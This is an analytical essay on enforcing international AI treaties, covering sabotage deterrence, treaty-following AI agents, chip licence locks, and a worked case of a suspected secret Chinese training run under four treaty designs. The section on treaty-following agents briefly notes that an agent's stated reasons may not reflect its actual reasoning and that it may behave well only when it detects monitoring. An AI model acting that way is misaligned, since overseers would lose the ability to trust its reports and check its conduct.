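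The draft justifies acting without approval on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country, perhaps too quickly for anyone to wait. A better argument is that the parties would have consented in advance, though this does not cover states that never joined. A 1960 treaty shows what can go wrong. It gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each a right to act to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited it when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and its troops are still there. The limits in such a clause depend heavily on the good faith of the state that invokes it.

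*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for force. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. China's nuclear programme is a closer precedent for a major power. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to attack it and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Before that test, China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but it now has hundreds of warheads.

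Supporters of the ban reply that signatories should make clear in advance that they are ready to use force, so that nobody miscalculates. If a violator still escalates, these supporters would accept even war, because they believe the alternative is human extinction. They imagine the United States, China, Russia and others acting together against one reckless government. That threat may be credible to a smaller country, but it is much less credible when the violator is the United States or China.

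### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect major powers to sabotage each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. They reason that no nuclear power would let a rival build a system that could neutralise its deterrent. The threatened state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and use missiles only as a last resort. If every government expects this, none should try to build such a system. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

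The clearest trigger Hendrycks and Khoja propose for disabling a rival's AI project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, keep data centres away from cities, and let others see more of what they are doing. The simplest form of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would lead to one, since governments that can disable each other's projects have a reason to prefer inspections.

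Several critics doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, who point out that a sabotaged state loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. In the model above, L is little more than the money already spent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still forces a racing state to spend on protection and steers it away from the riskiest methods. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

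Governments also have to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes, so governments could miss real projects or act on false alarms. Suppose one suspicious site in twenty hides a forbidden project, and intelligence agencies flag 80% of the sites that do and 10% of those that don't. Of 1,000 suspicious sites, they would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so about seven alarms in ten would be false. The United States may have acted on a false alarm in August 1998, when it destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan largely because a soil sample supposedly contained a nerve-gas ingredient. Later reporting cast serious doubt on the evidence.

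Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that there is no clear threshold for an attack and that the threat is not credible unless it extends to nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague red lines. Washington has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. David Abecassis, who worked on the second MIRI draft, thinks it might take only days or weeks.

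The most serious objection to these responses is the risk of escalation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI capability can't be counted the way missiles can, so two governments may each think they would win a war. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favour deterrence over racing but warn that deterrence could become dangerously unstable. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could stop those projects only with missiles.

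Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and that MAIM would reduce them by making reactions more predictable. They are right that governments would be tempted to sabotage a frightening rival even without MAIM. But a state that expects missiles has a reason to bury its data centres and hide its plans, which would make a treaty's satellites and registers less useful. MAIM's designers advise against such hardening, but the minimal version could not prevent it.

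Two proposals from RAND would reduce the fear that makes an attack attractive. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would rely on resilience without slowing AI progress. If a country could withstand a rival's temporary lead, the lead would be worth less, and a smaller penalty would deter cheating on an AI treaty. This depends on the lead being temporary.

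### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A state could also try to prevent its own AI systems from committing some violations. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that obey their government's instructions except when an action would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty rules that might apply, consider their plausible meanings, check any rulings by the treaty's tribunal, and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, the agent would refuse before any harm was done, and no council would have to meet.

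The idea could become more useful as AI does more of the engineering, because replacing people with obedient software removes potential whistleblowers from a secret project. An agent that refused to write code for an undeclared training run would restore part of the check that whistleblowers provide.

Present systems are too unreliable for the job, as the paper acknowledges. Anonymous AI-written arguments earned average to superior marks in a leading international law competition for students in 2025, but the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. An agent's stated reasons may also not reflect how it reached its answer, and it may behave well only when it detects signs of monitoring. A government could divide a forbidden project among many agents so that each task looked legal by itself, or flood the internet with misleading accounts of how states apply the treaty.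 If an agent broke the rules, the government might deny responsibility by blaming the software, leaving the injured state unsure whether it could lawfully take countermeasures. The paper suggests that the treaty should make each state responsible for its agents.

Other countries would need to know that the agents running were the approved ones. Inspectors could compare a fingerprint of each model's parameters with that of an approved version, and look for computing that did not match the agent's recorded reasoning. The agents could also report regularly to a certified server, where an independent AI system would check a random sample of their legal judgements. Each new version would need approval, possibly every few months.

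All these checks require access to the host's computers or accurate reports from them. A government that meant to cheat could keep its treaty-following agents in the declared data centres and use a hidden one to run an ordinary model that would not refuse prohibited work. Inspectors would have to find the hidden data centre before they could check it. Treaty-following agents would be better at helping an honest government show that its ministries and armed forces were not hiding violations from it.

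## One suspected violation under four treaty designs

Suppose American satellites find a steady source of heat at a Chinese army base where China has declared no computers. The heat and a new water-cooling plant suggest a load of about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, and an informant reports that engineers there have begun training a model. China denies it. Both countries belong to an AI treaty that requires them to declare large clusters and bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act and the campaign group PauseAI also use this threshold, though not as a ban, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

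At 40% of full speed, the 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or 29 days. After a week the run is a quarter done, and after a month it is finished. The run starts on the day the United States complains, which flatters every design, since a real complaint would probably come later.

### The case under each design

The first treaty has an agency like the IAEA, but without the exemption for nuclear-weapon states. Any member may give the agency evidence, and the director general then asks China for a special inspection. If China refuses, the agency's board can demand access and later refer the case to the Security Council. In the North Korean case, which gives a realistic timetable, the IAEA's director general asked for access on 9 February 1993, the Board backed him on 25 February, and it referred the case on 1 April. At that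 pace, the board would back the request on day 16, the run would finish on day 29, and on day 51 the case would reach the Security Council, where China could veto any penalty.

A majority council could be much faster. Under *Article III* of the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the United States needs eight of fifteen votes, and it can request an inspection without first waiting five days for an explanation. The draft gives the council no deadline. If the council took 96 hours, the limit in the test-ban treaty, China would have to open the base on day five. Within a week, either inspectors would be counting chips or China would be violating the treaty by keeping them out. China could still stall by rejecting inspectors, since *Article X* requires both sides to approve the team. But China could hardly empty the building unnoticed, because 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers and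 the lorries would show up in satellite images.

The two-power council follows the revised MIRI draft, in which the United States and China decide by unanimous consensus, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms. China acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours, sends an explanation on day five and votes against an inspection. The United States still has more evidence than satellite images, because the technical staff must give it every chip register and transfer record. Scher and colleagues require 14 days' notice and the staff's approval before anyone moves AI chips. China therefore could not claim it had meant to list the base in its next 90-day register, because it would have no approved transfer to show. The staff's director-general can also tighten the compute limits for thirty days without waiting for the council, but tighter limits would not stop a host that ignores the existing ones.

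Under the bilateral treaty, American officials may visit listed Chinese sites within their quota. The base is not on the list, so China can keep them out without breaking the treaty. The complaint goes to a joint commission, where China repeats its denial. If the 10,000 chips came from declared data centres, American inspectors could still find them missing, perhaps within days. But inspectors would learn nothing from counting chips elsewhere if the 10,000 came straight from an undeclared production line.

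| | Agency with referral | Majority council | Two-power council | Bilateral treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask to inspect the base? | The director general, on any member's evidence | Any party, with 8 of 15 votes | Any party, if both members agree | Nobody, though either side may raise it in the commission |
| Who may refuse? | China, in breach of the treaty | China, in breach, or 8 members, lawfully | China, lawfully | China, lawfully |
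| Known after a week | The evidence and a denial | A chip count or an open refusal | An explanation and a veto | A denial, and perhaps a count at one listed site |
| Known after a month | The board's demand and probably a second refusal | The same, plus a finding by majority vote | Any gaps in the chip records | Counts at several listed sites |
| Response left | A Security Council meeting, national sanctions, withdrawal | National sanctions, withdrawal, force under the draft | National sanctions, withdrawal, force under the draft | Suspension, withdrawal, national sanctions |

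If China accused the United States instead, the rules would give nearly the same results. The main difference is in the majority council, where the United States could probably count on Britain and France. China would need Russia and six of the ten elected members to get an American base inspected, while the United States would need only five to get a Chinese one inspected.

### What a refusal is worth

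None of the four designs gets inspectors into the base against China's will. They differ more in what other governments can conclude when China says no. If p is the chance that they gave to China's guilt beforehand, and b is the chance that an innocent host would also refuse, then after a refusal the chance of guilt is

p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × b],

assuming that a guilty host always refuses. Let p be 30%. Where refusal is a legal right, an innocent army with secrets to protect might well use it, say 60% of the time, and the chance of guilt rises only to 42%. Where refusal breaks the treaty, an innocent host might risk it 10% of the time, and the chance of guilt rises to 81%. The numbers are invented, but the direction is hard to dispute. A refusal under the two-power or bilateral treaty is weak evidence, and under the majority council it is strong.

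This matters because other governments' opinions may be the main restraint on a great power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that signatories cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure. Great powers would then have only minor material reasons to comply, and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation matters more if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trade, which is uncertain. If he is right, a treaty should make refusals as public and unambiguous as possible. The majority draft partly does this. Under *Article IV* of the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an agency that finds a violation must give all parties enough information to judge it for themselves. The clause covers only declared training runs, so it would not apply to the army base, but one added sentence could extend it to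 undeclared runs.

The bilateral treaty does better than the agency on speed, since American officials could be counting chips in China while the agency's board was still waiting to meet. Washington would trust its own officials' count, but countries such as Brazil or Indonesia might not.

By the end of the month, the remaining responses are much the same under every design, because most of them are up to individual states. Both MIRI drafts also permit force as a last resort. The two-power council reviews each attack afterwards, presumably by consensus, so China could veto a finding that it had trained the model, and the United States could bomb the base and then veto a finding that the attack was wrong. In the majority council, eight votes could condemn either country.

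### Where other proposals fit

The earliest of the other drafts would bring the case to the Security Council fastest, and with the least evidence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Each state must report suspected development of highly dangerous AI directly to the Security Council. The clause refers to suspicion of "an individual or group", which fits a company better than an army. The draft leaves an inspection protocol and an international agency to later negotiations. Disputing states choose their own peaceful means of settlement, so China could reject each method the United States suggested. No clause deals with a major power that refuses to cooperate. The United States could take its complaint to the Council on the first day, but it would have no independent finding to support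 it, as Russia had none for its biological weapons complaint in 2022.

Another problem is that Miotti's definition of FLOP counts only 32-bit operations, while developers now train large models mostly with shorter numbers. China could argue that very few of the operations in its run counted. Scher and colleagues avoid this by using the higher of the equivalent number of 16-bit operations and the total in whatever format the developer used.

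The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on national AI safety institutes. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and they would have to pause development of a model if the institutes judged its risk unacceptable. The paper's abstract gives a network of institutes the authority to pause development, but its list of provisions gives states "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, including pauses. According to the paper, an international institution to carry out inspections "may be beneficial". The treaty would ideally cover military models. The proposal contains no council, vote or referral, and does not address a major power that refuses to comply. Of the four designs, it is closest to the bilateral treaty, but it does not give states the right to visit each other's sites. In the case of the army base, the Chinese government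 would decide whether to stop.

The safety institutes are poorly equipped for this job. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the institutes it examined, including those of Britain, Japan, Korea and France, has enforcement powers. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are no better equipped. China has no central equivalent. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the American federal testing centre's budget at $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for the British institute, though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

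The "pause button" is meant to make refusal matter less by building enforcement into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes, among other things, licences that let a chip perform a fixed number of operations. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until an authority renews the licence. The limit works without an internet connection, and no one has to enter the building to enforce it.

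Whether this would stop the run depends on the size of the allowance. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over 10,000 H100s requires 10^21 FLOP from each chip, which takes 29 days. A monthly allowance would let the forbidden run finish before anyone could refuse a renewal, while a weekly one would stop it about a quarter of the way through. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a firmware version could be ready within a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years of research. An army could also use domestically made chips that lack the lock.

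The larger gap is in who controls the licences. The paper suggests that a national regulator or a treaty body could do so. A Chinese regulator would presumably renew the Chinese army's licence, and the paper gives no voting rule for a treaty body. Many of the other penalties, such as fines, blacklists and the loss of export privileges, suit companies better than states. The paper cites the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine on TD Bank as one precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates have struggled against powerful states, but do not explain what their own regime would do if such a state refused to comply.

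A stronger version would let each rival shut down the other's chips. Finke mentions this as the more favourable case, and Scher and colleagues list mutual kill switches as an option they left out of their draft. The United States would gain leverage because it could respond to a refusal at the army base by shutting down China's declared data centres, without a vote. But the arrangement would also let either country cripple the other's AI industry in a crisis over something else, which is probably reason enough for both to reject it.

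Among the 2026 proposals, *The Open-Weight Paradox* is closest to the agency with referral. A violator would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring, then lose its certification, and, for serious or repeated violations, go before a multilateral body modelled on the IAEA's Board. Other states could respond with export controls and cut the violator off from shared computing. Losing certification would have little effect on an army that uses its own hidden chips. OpenAI has endorsed an international body that the United States would lead and China would join, citing the IAEA as a possible model, according to Arab48 (2026). OpenAI's vice-president Chris Lehane spoke of common standards and links between national safety institutes, which would help little with a hidden site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the possibility of copying the Financial Action Task Force,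 whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance without a formal treaty. Such a review might establish that Chinese law covered military data centres, but it would not show what was happening inside one that China had failed to declare.

Two pieces from November 2026 focus on verification. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that limits on frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who include Chinese and Western researchers, examine how far the two countries could cooperate on checking AI commitments. They expect verification to widen what the countries can agree on. Their work is relevant to the bilateral design, and their collaboration is a sign that some Chinese scholars will discuss verification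 in print with foreigners, which Chinese officials have mostly avoided.

None of the four designs (MIRI's drafts, Miotti's, the Conditional treaty and the pause button) combines a neutral expert panel with a majority vote. Miotti allows for "independent evaluators" but doesn't say who would appoint them or who would act on their findings.

### If an ally is accused

If the base were in a country allied with China, the ally would have no veto, but under the first treaty China could use its own to protect the ally. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, both from 2026, draw this lesson from the nuclear regime, and the second recommends that AI institutions include some way to prevent such shielding. The majority council already has one, since China would need seven other members to block the inspection, just as it would for its own base. Those members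 might be harder to recruit, because China would be less likely to leave the treaty over another country's data centre.

The two-power council gives China a formal veto here too, but the council might work best in this case. China has little reason to want an ally to build dangerous AI in secret, and it may well have supplied the chips. It could publicly refuse the inspection while privately making the ally switch the machines off. The United States would then have to decide whether to accept China's assurance that the machines are off. Under the bilateral treaty, the ally has no obligations unless the text also covers chips that China owns or controls abroad.

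### If the accusation is false

The heat could come from a computer that simulates nuclear weapons. China would then be telling the truth about the training run and still have good reason to keep Americans out. Under the majority council, an inspection could clear China within a week, though China would lose some secrecy. If China refused under the two-power council or the bilateral treaty, the suspicion might last for years, because a lawful refusal doesn't show whether the host is guilty. China could invite inspectors under any of the four designs, and managed access would let it cover the screens while they looked at the hardware.

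The inspection might not clear the host completely. Scher and colleagues would require parties to declare every supercomputer, so an undeclared weapons simulator would break their agreement even if it had never trained a model. A treaty should probably treat this as a lesser violation and let the host correct it by declaring the machine. Otherwise an army that never carried out the suspected training run would have almost as much reason to refuse an inspection as one that did.

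A denial can also be sincere but wrong. The foreign ministry that answers the complaint may not know what the army is doing, and it has only five days to find out. Lee and Hedlin describe Chinese oversight of AI as divided among several agencies, and note that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

The false alarm is most dangerous where a treaty permits force. A frightened government might accept a heat source and an informant's report as the "credible evidence" that MIRI's drafts require. If a mistaken attack destroyed a Chinese weapons laboratory, China would be unlikely to keep its treaty promise not to retaliate.

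### If the major power has not joined

In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China sign the treaty, but Russia does not. Russia is a permanent member of the Security Council and has far less AI computing than the United States or China. If the base were Russian, the agency could not demand access, and Russia could veto Security Council sanctions. The majority council could ask for information, but Russia could ignore the request. The two-power council is weak when one of its members is the suspect, but here the United States and China could agree within hours to stop chip sales to Russia. Scher and colleagues' draft already denies AI chips to non-parties. The 10,000 chips in the base would keep running, but Russia would find it hard to get many more.

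If the outsider is China or the United States, neither the two-power council nor the bilateral treaty can exist. An agency or a majority council could still operate among the remaining countries. Those countries might slow China by withholding chip-making equipment, but they have no comparable leverage over the United States. They would more likely respond by giving up their own limits.

To allow for that possibility, Finke recommends letting a party withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Signatories could then leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had begun to build one. The twelve months' notice in MIRI's drafts makes it harder to leave on a pretext, but it could keep members bound for eight months after the outsider's data centre had opened.
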